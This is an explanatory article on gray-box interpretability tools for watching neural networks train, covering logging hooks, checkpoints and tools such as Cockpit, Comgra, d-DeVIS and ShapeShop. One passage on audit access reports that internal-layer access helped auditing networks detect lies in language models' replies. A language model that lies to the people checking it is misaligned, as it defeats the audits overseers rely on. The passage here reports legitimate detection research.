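# Gray-box interpretability tools for showing how deep neural networks train

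## What is a gray-box tool for neural networks?

A gray-box tool for a neural network is an interface that shows selected parts of the network's internal computation as pictures or summary figures, rather than the full set of numbers. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of adjustable numbers, and training adjusts them using examples. Gray-box tools belong to interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what happens inside such programs. People who build networks want these tools to find out why a network is training badly and to understand how networks learn.

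### How a small network trains

*Basic classification*, a tutorial for the widely used programming library TensorFlow, trains a network to sort small pictures of clothing into ten kinds, such as sneaker, shirt and ankle boot. Each picture measures 28 by 28 pixels, so the network takes in 784 brightness values. These values go to a layer of 128 units, a layer being a set of units that compute side by side. This is called a hidden layer because it lies between the input and the output. Its results go to a second layer of ten units, which output one score for each kind of clothing. The kind with the highest score is the network's answer.

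Each hidden unit multiplies every brightness value by a number of its own, called a weight, adds up the products together with one more adjustable number, the bias, and replaces a negative result with zero:

$$a_j = \max\Big(0,\; b_j + \sum_{i=1}^{784} w_{ij}\,x_i\Big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight that unit $j$ applies to it, and $b_j$ is the unit's bias. The result $a_j$ is the unit's activation, which changes with the picture. If a unit outputs high numbers for clothes with long sleeves and low numbers for everything else, long sleeves are a hidden-layer feature of this network. (Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* uses "feature" on its own only for an input variable, which here would be a single pixel.) The network's two layers have 101,770 weights and biases in total.

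Training usually starts from random weights. The program takes a batch of 32 pictures, computes their scores and compares them with the correct labels. A loss function turns the comparison into one number, the loss, which is low when the scores fit the labels. An algorithm called backpropagation then works backward through the layers and computes the gradient, which gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Last, the program moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest version,

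$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where $L$ is the loss and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the move. (The tutorial uses Adam, a refinement that adapts the size for each weight.) One such cycle is a training step. With 60,000 training pictures and 32 per step, 1,875 steps take the program through the whole training set once, and that is an epoch. The tutorial's run lasts ten epochs, or 18,750 steps.

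The programmer sees very little of this. The tutorial's program prints the loss and the accuracy. Over the ten epochs, the loss falls from 0.62 to 0.24 and accuracy on the training pictures rises from 78% to 91%. Accuracy is 88.6% on 10,000 pictures kept out of training. A training run is usually shown as a loss curve, which plots the loss against the number of steps. The curve can look normal even when, say, 40 of the 128 hidden units output zero for every picture, because the other 88 may well be enough for the task.

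Examining the middle of a training run afterward requires a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. TensorFlow's *Training checkpoints* explains that a checkpoint holds the exact value of every parameter but no description of the computation, so it is of little use without the source code. The guide's example program saves a checkpoint every ten steps and keeps only the latest three. This is enough to resume training after a crash, but it deletes most of the checkpoints needed to study how the network changed.

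### Black-box, gray-box and white-box tools

A black-box tool uses only a model's inputs and outputs. For the clothing classifier, it might run the 10,000 test pictures through the network and count how many shirts the network labels as T-shirts. The count would reveal a weakness but not where in the network it arises.

A white-box tool works with all of a network's internals, including every weight and gradient. *The Architect* (Jubair and Yeh, 2026) describes a system that generates an Excel workbook containing the inputs, weights, activations, losses, gradients and weight updates of a small network, with a separate sheet for each epoch. When a user edits a weight, Excel recalculates everything that depends on it. Jubair and Yeh deliberately restrict the system to small networks for teaching and diagnosis, and the clothing classifier shows why. Its weights alone would fill over a million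 cells across ten epoch sheets, and a record of them after every training step would contain 1.9 billion numbers, too many for anyone to read.

Someone therefore has to select what to show. Even *The Architect*, a white-box tool, includes a gray-box dashboard that summarises the loss and the changes in each layer across epochs. For the clothing classifier, a gray-box tool might draw a histogram of the 128 activations, plot the average size of the gradient in each layer as a line, or show the ten pictures to which one unit responds most strongly. The drawback is that the designer decides in advance what to leave out. For example, a histogram of activations would reveal that many units are stuck at zero, but not that a tenth of the labels are wrong.

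### Two meanings of "gray-box"

The term comes from software testing. A glossary entry from NIST, the US standards agency, gives "gray box testing" as another name for *focused testing*, which assumes some knowledge of a system's internal structure. In work on neural networks, the term has two easily confused meanings. It can describe a design choice about what a tool's user sees, as above, or how much access a model's owner grants to an outsider.

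In current writing on AI policy, "gray-box" usually describes how much access an auditor has to a system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) gives the standard account. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs to a system and analyze the outputs. Gray-box access adds limited internal information, such as the activations of some units or the probabilities from which the system samples its output. It comes in degrees, which the paper calls "many corresponding shades of grey". White-box access is full access, including the weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further).

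Later authors draw the boundaries differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, but *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts it in a separate "outside-the-box" category with source code and training data. *Diff Mining* (2026) uses "graybox" for a method of comparing a language model before and after fine-tuning that needs the model's output probabilities but nothing from its interior. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a grey-box investigator has logs, prompts and records of the system's actions but not the model's internals, so a display of hidden-layer activations would not be gray-box by that definition.

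Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, replace the three labels with a scale. The lowest level is the model's output alone, the next adds the raw scores behind the output, and each further level adds one more hidden layer, starting from the output end. They trained small auditing networks at each level and measured how well these performed. Opening the first hidden layer made the crucial difference in detecting lies in the replies of four large language models, and deeper access added little. Access to hidden layers was decisive for catching a developer who reports a classifier's response to a different input from the one the auditor sent. Access mattered less than the number of queries and the size of the auditing network for estimating how far a classifier's average predictions differ between two groups of people. A partial view can therefore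 be enough for some purposes. But in these experiments the auditing was done by software trained for the job, and a person looking at a screen may need something quite different.

A tool can be gray-box in one of the two senses but not the other, because producing a gray-box display may require white-box access. Developers usually collect activations with a logging hook, a piece of code attached to the running network. The documentation page *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook* for PyTorch, another popular library, describes a hook that the library calls each time a part of the network has computed its output. The hook receives that part of the network itself, along with its input and output, so whoever writes the hook can read the weights too. The tool is still gray-box for a student who later opens the finished display in a web browser and may have no other access to the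 model.

### d-DeVIS, a self-described gray-box debugger

Islam, Debnath and colleagues (2018) used the term in the display sense in *A Gray Box Interpretable Visual Debugging Approach for Deep Sequence Learning Model*. Their web application, d-DeVIS, is based on what they call the gray-box concept, in which the "outcome of an internal block is transparent to the users". It shows the inside of a network that recognises the spoken English digits zero to nine from one-second recordings.

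The network takes spectrograms as input, which are pictures of a sound with time along one axis, pitch along the other and loudness as brightness. It is a convolutional network, so its hidden layers consist of filters. A filter is a small grid of weights that slides across the picture and computes one activation at each position, so its output is also a picture. The first layer has 16 filters of 7 by 7, the second 16 of 5 by 5, and the third 32 of 3 by 3. Islam and colleagues trained it with little tuning to 95% accuracy on recordings they had set aside for validation.

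A user of d-DeVIS uploads a recording or speaks into a microphone. The server converts the sound to a spectrogram, runs it through the network and returns the predicted digit and the output of the filters in each layer. Each filter's output appears as a spectrogram, which the user can enlarge or play as sound. The application produces this sound with an inverse Fourier transform. The sound is probably a rough rendering, because a spectrogram of loudness normally discards the timing of the individual waves, and Islam and colleagues do not explain how they restore it. Another button shows how the weights in each layer are distributed.

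The user can then edit the recording and run it again. The six available edits are cutting out a slice, cross-fading, making the beginning louder and the end quieter, playing the sound twice, reversing it, and fading it in and out. A second view shows two recordings side by side with their predictions and filter outputs. A user could reverse a spoken "five", see whether the prediction changes, and look for the layer where the two versions begin to differ. Islam and colleagues call the edited recordings adversarial, but that word usually refers to inputs that an attacker has calculated to fool a network, and these are ordinary edits made by hand.

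Islam and colleagues name ShapeShop, a system that Hohman, Hodas and Chau (2017) built for image classifiers, as one of the tools they modelled theirs on. Even the papers on these two tools do not use the label "gray-box" consistently. The d-DeVIS paper describes ShapeShop's approach as gray-box in its introduction but groups it with black-box visualisations about a page later, and Hohman and colleagues never use the term. *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (2018), a survey of the field, classifies ShapeShop as a tool for interactive experimentation, where people ask "what if?" by changing the data.

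In ShapeShop the user changes the training data by picking a few simple images, such as a vertical line, a hollow circle or a patch of noise. The user also chooses a type of network and the number of epochs. The system immediately trains a new classifier on ten noisy copies of each image. It then freezes the weights and runs class activation maximisation, which starts from an image, such as an all-black one, and adjusts the pixels step by step to raise the network's output for one class. The user sees the resulting image for each class, with a number from 0 to 1 for how closely it correlates with the original drawing.

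Every classifier in ShapeShop reaches more than 99% accuracy, yet the images differ a great deal. When Hohman and colleagues trained a network on only a vertical and a horizontal line, the image for "vertical" contained a dark horizontal band. The network was recognising one line largely by the absence of the other, which no accuracy figure would have revealed. After they added two circles to the training set, the dark bands faded and the correlations for the two lines rose to 0.52 and 0.53. Two kinds of noise raised them to 0.59 and 0.57. They report no repeat runs, so chance may account for part of the rise.

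ShapeShop comes closer to training than d-DeVIS does, because its user chooses the training data, but it still shows only the end of each run. A user could train for one epoch, then five, then twenty, and compare the images. However, each click trains a new classifier, so the images would come from separate runs rather than from stages of one run.

d-DeVIS does not go even that far, although its stated aims do. One of its four design goals is to let users understand "how the features of the hidden layers affect the training". But Islam and colleagues trained the network beforehand, saved it, and built an interface that runs new recordings through the finished weights. Nothing on the screen dates from before the end of training. The interface contains no loss curve, no gradients and no earlier checkpoint against which to compare a filter. A user can see that the thirteenth filter of the first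 layer responds to some band of pitch, but not when it began to do so, or whether it ever stopped changing.

The evidence that the tool works is also thin. Islam and colleagues describe three use cases: exploring audio, teaching, and experiments by enthusiasts. Nobody finds a fault in a network in any of them, even though the tool is a debugger. Islam and colleagues conclude that d-DeVIS gave users a better intuition for the model's reasoning, but they report no user study to support this. Hohman and colleagues had only planned an evaluation of ShapeShop when they published. Later work on *The Architect* has a similar gap. In a graduate course, 76 of 82 students handed in workbooks made with it, so students can evidently use it, but Jubair and Yeh leave formal evidence of better learning or debugging to future work.

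Two questions remain after d-DeVIS. The first is what it takes to show the features of a hidden layer forming and changing over thousands of training steps. The second is whether seeing this helps people find faults sooner or better understand how the network learned.

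## What can be measured while a network trains, and at what cost?

An interface can show how a network trains only by using data that was recorded during the run or can be recomputed from a checkpoint. Each training step produces activations, gradients and weight changes, which the next step normally overwrites. Saving everything would fill the disk and slow training for all but the smallest networks, so developers have to choose what to record and how often.

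### How a logging hook works

In PyTorch, each layer is a module, a piece of code with a function that computes the layer's output. The rest of the program calls the module, and PyTorch then runs the function along with any attached hooks. *PyTorch hooks Part 2*, a post on the library's developer forum, explains that hooks are possible because the program calls the module instead of running the function directly.

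With hooks on the 128-unit hidden layer of the clothing classifier, one training step would go like this:

1. The program sends a batch of 32 pictures through the network. Once the hidden layer has computed its output, PyTorch calls the forward hook and passes it a table of 32 by 128 activations. The hook saves the table, or computes a few figures from it and saves those.
2. When backpropagation reaches the hidden layer, PyTorch calls the backward hook with another table of 32 by 128 numbers, which give the gradient of the loss with respect to each activation.
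3. Backpropagation also leaves a gradient for every weight in memory. The logging code reads these before the program clears them for the next step.
4. The logging code copies the weights, lets the program change them, and subtracts the old values from the new. The difference is the weight update. The simplest training rule needs no copy, because the update is just the gradient times $-\eta$. With Adam the update also depends on earlier gradients.

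The numbers in steps 2 and 3 are closely related. If $\delta_j$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weighted sum in unit $j$, before the unit replaces negative results with zero, then one picture contributes

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{ij}} = \delta_j\,x_i$$

to the gradient of the weight from pixel $i$. A unit with $\delta_j = 0$ for every picture therefore learns nothing, and the size of the gradient depends directly on the scale of the input.

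A mistake in a hook could change the training that the hook is supposed to observe. According to PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_full_backward_hook*, a backward hook may return its own gradient, which PyTorch then uses in place of the original. The function described on that page attaches one hook to every module at once and is intended only for debugging and measuring performance.

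### Full tensors, histograms and summary numbers

A hook can save the full tensor (the whole array of numbers), a histogram of it, or a few summary numbers such as the mean. The full tensor takes far more storage than the other two. A convolutional layer with 64 channels, one for each filter, and 56 by 56 values in each channel outputs 200,704 activations for a single input, or about 0.8 MB in 32-bit numbers. To watch this layer change, a developer might run a probe set, a fixed set of inputs, through successive checkpoints. With 1,000 inputs and 100 checkpoints, the activations of this one layer take about 80 GB.

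Saving only the mean of each channel, instead of all its values, reduces storage by a factor of 3,136. This leaves 64 numbers per input, or about 26 MB for 1,000 inputs at 100 checkpoints. A 50-bin histogram for each channel, pooled over the inputs, would take 1.3 MB for the same 100 checkpoints.

Each summary loses different information. Suppose a channel outputs 10 at the one position where it detects the buckle of a sandal, and zero everywhere else. Its mean is about 0.003, the same as that of a channel that outputs 0.003 at every position and detects nothing in particular. The histogram distinguishes these two channels but doesn't show which picture contained the buckle. A reasonable compromise is to save full tensors for ten inputs, which takes 0.8 GB, and summaries for the rest.

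Memory use during training is a separate problem, and gradients are the worst case. *COCKPIT* (Schneider, Dangel and Hennig, 2021) describes a debugging tool for PyTorch that uses a separate gradient for each example in a batch, whereas ordinary training needs only the average. In one test network, the 895,210 weights occupy 3.4 MB, while the separate gradients for a batch of 128 images occupy 437 MB.

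Cockpit avoids holding all of this in memory at once. As soon as backpropagation finishes with a layer, a hook condenses that layer's gradients into a histogram and frees the memory. Peak memory use then depends only on the largest layer, which has 589,824 weights and needs 288 MB. This helps much less when one layer contains nearly all the weights, as in another of the paper's networks, where one layer has 3.2 million of the 3.3 million.

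### Deciding what to record before the run

A developer who forgets to record something during training may have to train the network again. Dietz, Fellenz and colleagues (2024) built *Comgra*, a PyTorch library, to address this problem. It records a broad selection of tensors during training and lets the user decide later how to look at them. The developer names the tensors to record, and Comgra draws a graph of how they depend on one another. In a browser, the user clicks on a tensor and picks a training step, and can then switch between values and gradients, or between a summary of the batch and a single example.

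This postpones only part of the decision. Suppose a developer suspects, after training, that a network uses its shortcut connections more for long inputs than for short ones. Dietz and colleagues say that the developer can check this with Comgra in a couple of minutes if they labelled the batches by length and recorded the tensors on both branches. If either is missing, the developer needs a new run.

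Comgra also lets the developer vary how often it records. It can save many steps early in training, when networks usually change fastest, and fewer later on. Each type of input can have its own schedule, so that rare types are still recorded often enough. In the 2024 version, however, recording had to be set before a step began, so a sudden jump in the loss could not trigger a recording of the activations that had produced it. Dietz and colleagues were working on a version that would allow this.

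One of the statistics they find most useful is the variance of a tensor across a batch. If the variance falls toward zero, the layer is producing nearly the same output for every input. If it keeps growing, the gradients may be pushing the values steadily in one direction. Growing variance is harder to notice because the network can still solve its task, though less efficiently.

Dietz and colleagues, who developed Comgra, used it to find a similar bug in one of their own networks. The bug slowed training but did not stop it. They think it very unlikely that they would have noticed it otherwise, but this is a single anecdote. They also say that recording causes no noticeable loss in performance, but give no measurements.

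### What a checkpoint can recover

Checkpoints let developers recover measurements they didn't log during training. *Multiversion Hindsight Logging for Continuous Training* (2023) describes FlorDB, a system that adds logging statements to training runs that have already finished. In its main example, a developer has trained several versions of a model before deciding that she needs its F1-score for pedestrians, a measure that combines how many of them it finds with how many of its detections are correct. She adds one logging line to her current code, and FlorDB inserts the line into the code of each earlier version and runs it again.

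The score depends only on the finished model, so FlorDB loads the final weights and skips the main training loop. When Alice wants to check the score at every epoch, FlorDB loads the checkpoint from the end of each epoch and runs the validation code, skipping the training steps in between. *Flow with FlorDB* (2024) calls the amount of information a developer can recover this way "effectively unbounded".

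A checkpoint is enough to compute any quantity that depends only on the weights and on data the developer still has. Examples include the activations for a probe set, a histogram of the weights, the distance from the initial weights and the gradient on a batch of the developer's choice. But a checkpoint contains no record of the training that led to it, which anyone studying training dynamics also needs.

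If the clothing classifier saves one checkpoint per epoch, the size of the gradient at step 1,000 is lost. The only way to get it back is to retrain from the initial weights for 1,000 steps. To reproduce the original run, the program must restore the order of the pictures and the state of the random number generator. If it starts from a later checkpoint, it must also restore the running averages that Adam keeps. Even then, small rounding differences between runs on a graphics processor (GPU) can add up.

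### Cockpit's measures

Schneider and colleagues compare engineers who watch only the loss to pilots flying without instruments. Cockpit therefore displays a panel of measures that it updates as the network trains. In the definitions below, $\theta_t$ is the vector of all the weights at step $t$, $g_n$ is the gradient from example $n$, $g$ is the average gradient over the $m$ examples in a batch, and double bars denote a vector's Euclidean length. The Hessian, $H$, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how quickly the gradient changes as the weights change.

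| Measure | Definition | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | $\lVert g \rVert$ | How steep is the loss at this point? |
| Update size | $\lVert \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t \rVert$ | How far did the last step move the weights? |
| Distance from initialisation | $\lVert \theta_t-\theta_0 \rVert$ | Are the weights still moving away from their starting point? |
| Norm test | $\frac{1}{\lVert g \rVert}\sqrt{\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_n \lVert g_n-g \rVert^2}$ | How noisy is the batch's gradient? |
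| Inner product test | The same, counting only the part of $g_n-g$ parallel to $g$ | How much of the noise affects the gradient's length? |
| Orthogonality test | The same, counting only the part at right angles to $g$ | How much of the noise affects its direction? |
| Gradient histogram | Counts of all the entries in all the $g_n$ | Are the gradients a reasonable size, and are many close to zero? |
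| Two-dimensional histogram | Counts of pairs of a weight and its gradient | Which sizes of weight receive which gradients? |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Curvature of the loss in its most sharply curved direction | How narrow is the sharpest valley? |
| Hessian trace | Sum of the diagonal of $H$ | How curved is the loss on average? |
| Takeuchi information criterion | Each weight's mean squared gradient divided by its curvature, summed over the weights | How much worse might the network do on new data? |
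| Alpha | Position of a step on a parabola fitted to the loss | Did the step stop short of the minimum or go past it? |

Several of these measurements are useful mainly in combination. A small update size means the weights are barely moving, either because the learning rate is too low or because the loss is flat, and the gradient norm shows which. If the updates stay large but the distance from initialisation stops growing, the weights are probably moving back and forth without making progress.

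To illustrate the noise tests, suppose a network has two weights and a batch has two examples, with gradients (3, 1) and (1, −1). The average gradient is (2, 0). The two gradients have the same sign but different sizes for the first weight, and opposite signs for the second. The norm test gives 0.71, while the inner product and orthogonality tests give 0.5 each. (The squares of the last two always add up to the square of the first.) Schneider and colleagues took the norm test from a method that enlarges the batch when the value exceeds 0.9. Cockpit displays the value, and the user decides whether to change the batch size.

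The Hessian is far too large to compute in full. For the network with 895,210 weights, it has about 800 billion entries. Cockpit finds the largest eigenvalue by power iteration. It starts with some direction in the space of weights and repeatedly multiplies it by the Hessian, which turns it toward the direction of sharpest curvature. Each multiplication takes about as much computation as one gradient and doesn't require building the full matrix. Cockpit stops after at most 100 multiplications.

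The largest eigenvalue matters because a single sharp direction can limit the learning rate for all the others. For the loss $L = \tfrac{1}{2}(100x^2 + y^2)$, the eigenvalues are 100 and 1, and the trace is 101. Any learning rate above 0.02 makes $x$ grow in magnitude at every step, although $y$ would still shrink at any rate below 2. This limit is exact only for simple bowl-shaped losses like this one, but a large eigenvalue can still be a sign that training is about to become unstable.

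Cockpit does not record activations. It can show that a layer receives almost no gradient, but not which features the layer has learned. To see those features, a developer needs pictures of the activations.

### Two opposite faults with the same loss curve

Alpha can distinguish two faults that look identical on a loss curve. For example, a network might have a single weight $x$, which starts at $x = 1$, and the loss $L = x^2/2$. The gradient is $x$, so a step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weight to $(1-\eta)x$.

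With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight goes from 1 to 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. With a learning rate of 1.9, it goes from 1 to −0.9, 0.81 and −0.729. Squaring the weight removes its sign, so both runs have losses of 0.5, 0.405, 0.328 and 0.266, and every step multiplies the loss by 0.81. But the first run is moving slowly down one side of the valley and would converge faster with a higher learning rate, while the second is jumping from side to side and would converge faster with a lower one. A programmer who tried to speed up the second run by raising its learning rate past 2 would make the loss grow without limit.

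The saved weights might not help either. The two runs have the same weight after any even number of steps, so a program that saves a checkpoint every ten steps would save identical weights for both.

Cockpit fits a parabola to the loss along the direction of the step,

$$f(\tau) = w_0 + w_1\tau + w_2\tau^2$$

where $\tau$ is the distance from the starting point. The parabola falls to its minimum and climbs back to its starting height at $\tau = -w_1/w_2$, on the far side of the valley. If the step has length $t$, then

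$$\alpha = \frac{2t}{-w_1/w_2} - 1$$

An alpha of −1 means the weights did not move, 0 means they landed on the minimum, and 1 means they landed at the same height on the opposite side. In the example, the loss along the first step is $f(\tau) = \tfrac{1}{2} - \tau + \tfrac{1}{2}\tau^2$, which returns to its starting value at $\tau = 2$. Alpha is −0.9 for the step of length 0.1 and +0.9 for the step of length 1.9. These values stay the same for the rest of each run because the steps shrink in proportion to the width of the valley.

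The update size also differs between the two runs (0.1 and 1.9), but a programmer cannot tell whether 1.9 is too far without knowing how wide the valley is. Alpha takes that width into account.

In a real network the fit is less certain. Cockpit uses the loss and the slope at both ends of the step, taken from two different batches to avoid extra computation. It estimates how noisy each of these four numbers is and gives the noisier ones less weight. If the fitted curve bends downward and so has no minimum, Cockpit's code records an alpha of −1, the same value as for a step of zero length. Many values at −1 can therefore mean either that the steps are tiny or that the loss was still falling ever more steeply where they ended.

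Schneider and colleagues trained networks on four standard problems with different learning rates and compared each run's final test accuracy with its median alpha. All the runs with good accuracy had a median above zero rather than near it, so their steps typically went somewhat past the minimum.

This may be because a step that overshoots across a valley also travels farther along it. In the two-weight example above, a learning rate of 0.01 brings $x$ to its minimum in one step but shrinks $y$ by only 1% per step. A rate of 0.019 makes $x$ bounce across its minimum but shrinks $y$ almost twice as fast. Overshooting speeds up early progress but does not settle down by itself, which fits the common practice of lowering the learning rate later in training.

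No single value of alpha was best for every problem. On the simplest one, a small network for handwritten digits, training behaved much more like textbook optimisation, and extreme overshooting reduced accuracy. A programmer can use alpha to detect a step size that is far off, but these results do not establish a target value.

### Finding planted faults with Cockpit

Schneider and colleagues also trained two networks, each with a deliberate fault, and looked for the faults on Cockpit's displays. The first fault was data that had not been rescaled. CIFAR-10, a popular collection of small colour photographs, stores brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which programmers normally rescale to between 0 and 1. Forgetting this step produces no error message, and the pictures still look right on the screen because common plotting software adjusts the brightness automatically.

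The gradients do change, because a weight's gradient in the first layer is proportional to its input. Cockpit's gradient histogram has a default range of about −1 to 1, chosen to make such problems obvious, and the gradients for the unscaled pictures visibly failed to fit the normal pattern. The effect was less dramatic but still present for a network with 138 million weights and larger photographs. The histogram shows that the gradients are unusual in size but not why. Badly chosen initial weights could have a similar effect, so the user still has to think of checking the data.

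The other fault was in the architecture. Schneider and colleagues trained two versions of the network with 895,210 weights, one using the clothing classifier's rule, which replaces negative values with zero, and one using the sigmoid, an older function that squeezes every value into the range from 0 to 1. The sigmoid's slope is never more than 0.25, so the gradient tends to shrink each time backpropagation passes through it, a problem called vanishing gradients. Over five layers, the slopes alone multiply the gradient by at most 0.001.

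The sigmoid network trained considerably worse than the healthy network, but a histogram of all its gradients looked much the same. Separate histograms for each layer showed that most of the gradients in several layers were practically zero. This wasn't visible in the combined histogram because most of the weights are in the layers near the output, and the largest layer alone has about two thirds of the total. A tool that saves only one summary for the whole network would have missed the fault, no matter how often it recorded.

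Both demonstrations show that someone who knows where to look can see signs of the faults. Schneider and colleagues planted the faults themselves and showed each faulty network beside a healthy one, which a practitioner usually does not have. They suggest a larger user study.

In another run, on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs, the loss, the gradient norm and the distance from initialisation hardly changed for roughly the first 100 steps. The largest Hessian eigenvalue, a curvature measure that takes more computation than those three, fell steadily over the same period, and after step 100 the network began to learn. An engineer who saw only the first three measures might have stopped the run and chosen new initial weights. Schneider and colleagues recommend recording often at the start and at ever longer intervals afterward, and Comgra allows a similar schedule.

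The gradient norm also rose during this run. It fell toward zero on two simple bowl-shaped problems, as textbook theory predicts. A rising gradient norm in a deep network is therefore not necessarily a sign of a fault.

### What the measurements cost in time

Cockpit's *configuration* groups its measures by computational overhead. The "economy" setting records the loss, alpha, the update size, the distance from initialisation, the gradient norm, the three noise tests and the one-dimensional gradient histogram. "Business" adds the Hessian trace and the Takeuchi criterion. "Full" adds the largest Hessian eigenvalue and the two-dimensional histogram.

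Schneider and colleagues treat a doubling of the training time as the most that a user would accept. They measured the overhead for the network with 895,210 weights on one GPU:

- **Economy** stays well below that limit even when Cockpit records every step. The measures that need only gradients add at most about 25% each, and some are almost free.
- **Business** adds 140% at every step, which is over the limit. Computing the same measures separately would add more than 200%, but many of them share intermediate results.
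- **Full** causes no major slowdown if Cockpit updates it every 64 steps, or about five times per epoch.

Recording once per epoch adds almost no overhead in any configuration. The overhead is higher on a CPU, which can do less of the extra work in parallel. Part of the overhead of the "full" configuration came from an inefficient GPU implementation of the two-dimensional histogram, which Schneider and colleagues expected later software to fix.

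Larger networks are harder to monitor. For ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the economy configuration stayed within the limit only when Cockpit recorded every fourth step or less often, and the full configuration slowed training almost prohibitively. ResNet-50 normally contains batch normalisation layers, which rescale each activation using the average and spread of the whole batch. The output for one picture then depends on the other pictures, so a separate gradient for each picture is not well defined. Schneider and colleagues therefore replaced these layers with ones that return their input unchanged. The timings are still informative, but Cockpit could not have monitored the standard version of ResNet-50 in this way.

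### What experiment trackers record by default

Most developers use an experiment tracker, a program that stores numbers from training runs and plots them. Popular trackers can draw histograms of weights and gradients, but in 2026 they usually do so only if the developer turns this on.

TensorBoard, which Google developed for TensorFlow, is one of the best-known tools. Keras' *TensorBoard* describes how Keras, a library for building networks, connects to it. By default, Keras sends it the loss and the developer's chosen metrics once per epoch, and does not send weight histograms. The clothing classifier's 18,750 training steps therefore produce ten points on each curve. A developer can have Keras write after every batch, but this may slow training.

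Comet, a commercial tracker, had similar defaults in July 2026. It automatically saved the code, settings, metrics and hardware details, and could estimate a run's carbon dioxide emissions if the developer had installed another package. Automatic histograms of weights, gradients and activations were off by default.

Weights & Biases (W&B), a rival service, automatically records processor use and whatever the program prints, but developers have to log the loss themselves. To see gradients, they must call the function `watch`, which attaches hooks to the model. According to W&B's *how do i log gradients and model weights with wandb watch*, W&B then saves histograms every 1,000 batches by default. W&B says intervals of 50 to 200 batches are typical and warns that recording every batch can slow training significantly.

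In a forum thread titled *Wandb.watch doesnt log anything for me*, a user could see the loss but no gradients, because the default interval delays the first histogram until after 1,000 steps. The user had expected one after the first step. A reply confirmed that there was no way to start recording earlier without shortening the interval. For the clothing classifier, the first histogram would appear more than halfway through the first epoch, too late to show the early phase that Schneider and colleagues found so informative.

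Hugging Face, whose software many developers use to train language models, leaves even the choice of tracker to the user. For version 5.8.1 of its Transformers library, Hugging Face's *Callbacks* gives "none" as the default destination for training reports. Connecting W&B does not turn on gradient histograms. The library does print one internal measure, the gradient norm, next to the loss, according to a forum post, *Trainer.train() prints some values like loss, grad_norm etc. to the console*. The norm is a single number for the whole network, so it could not have shown which layers of the sigmoid network had stopped learning.

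## How do the tools show what a hidden layer has learned?

Gray-box tools mainly use four displays to show which features a hidden layer has learned: an activation map for one input, the dataset examples that activate a unit most, a synthetic image generated to activate the unit, and a projection of a whole layer. Developers can produce all four from a finished network or any checkpoint, but researchers have mostly tested them on finished image classifiers.

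### Activation maps for one input

An activation map shows where in a picture one channel of a convolutional layer responds. d-DeVIS displays such maps on their own, as small spectrograms. For photographs, tools often lay the map over the original picture. Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen (2026), in *ChannelExplorer*, describe a web tool that does this in four steps:

1. Save the channel's activations for the picture. In the last convolutional layer of InceptionV3, the image classifier in most of their examples, these form a grid of 8 by 8 numbers.
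2. Rescale the numbers to the highest and lowest activation anywhere in the layer, so that a colour means the same thing for every channel.
3. Enlarge the grid to the size of the picture, filling the gaps by interpolation.
4. Turn the numbers into colours and blend them with the picture.

If the colour is strongest over a dog's eyes, the channel may detect eyes, dark round spots, or faces in general, and the user needs more pictures to tell which. Enlarging the map smoothly makes it look more precise than it is, because each of the 64 numbers stands for a patch about 37 pixels wide and depends on a considerably larger area.

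This layer has 2,048 channels, too many to inspect one by one, so ChannelExplorer reduces each map to one number. By default, this is the sum of all activations above an automatically chosen threshold, ignoring their signs so that large positive and negative activations don't cancel out. A heatmap then shows one row per channel and one column per picture. A channel that responds only to tiger sharks appears as a dark stripe across the tiger shark columns. The tool puts the channels that differ most between classes at the top.

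Near the bottom, Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues found channels that respond to the border or the bottom left corner of every picture. When they removed up to 74% of the layer's channels, mean average precision, a measure of how well the network classifies, was 0.498 instead of 0.500. Many of these channels are evidently dispensable, but finding them may not require a person with a heatmap. On another network, two automatic methods that removed 40% of a layer's weights did about as well as manual selection.

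### The dataset examples that excite a unit most

To find out what a unit responds to in general, a tool can run a whole dataset through the network, record one activation value per picture for that unit, and show the pictures with the highest values. For a convolutional channel, this value is usually the average over the activation map. The user then tries to find what, say, the top nine pictures have in common.

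The top pictures for a unit may have too much in common to show which feature it responds to. If the top nine for a unit in the clothing classifier are all pullovers, the user can't tell whether the unit responds to long sleeves or to the whole shape. Similarly, if the top photographs for a unit all show dog faces, the user can't tell whether it responds to the eyes or to the whole face.

Nine pictures out of 50,000 are also just the top 0.02%. A unit may respond to several unrelated things, and the weaker ones may never make it into the top nine. (Sparse autoencoders, which researchers use mainly on language models, are an attempt to separate such mixtures.)

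### Synthetic images made by activation maximisation

Activation maximisation avoids the dataset and builds a picture for the unit from scratch. ShapeShop does this for a network's output classes, and the same method works for any hidden unit. The program looks for the picture

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big[\,a_j(x) - \lambda R(x)\,\big]$$

where $a_j(x)$ is the activation of unit $j$ for picture $x$, $R(x)$ is a penalty for pictures that look unnatural, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. As in ShapeShop, the program adjusts the pixels step by step and leaves the weights alone, but it usually starts from random noise. Researchers call the result a feature visualisation.

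The clothing classifier shows why the penalty, or regularisation, is necessary. While a hidden unit is active, its activation is a weighted sum of the pixels, so raising pixel $i$ changes the activation by $w_{ij}$ per unit of brightness. Without a limit, the pixel values would grow forever. If the program only keeps brightness between 0 and 1, every pixel with a positive weight ends up white and every pixel with a negative weight ends up black. A weight of 0.0001 then has the same effect on the picture as a weight of 1, and the result can look like static.

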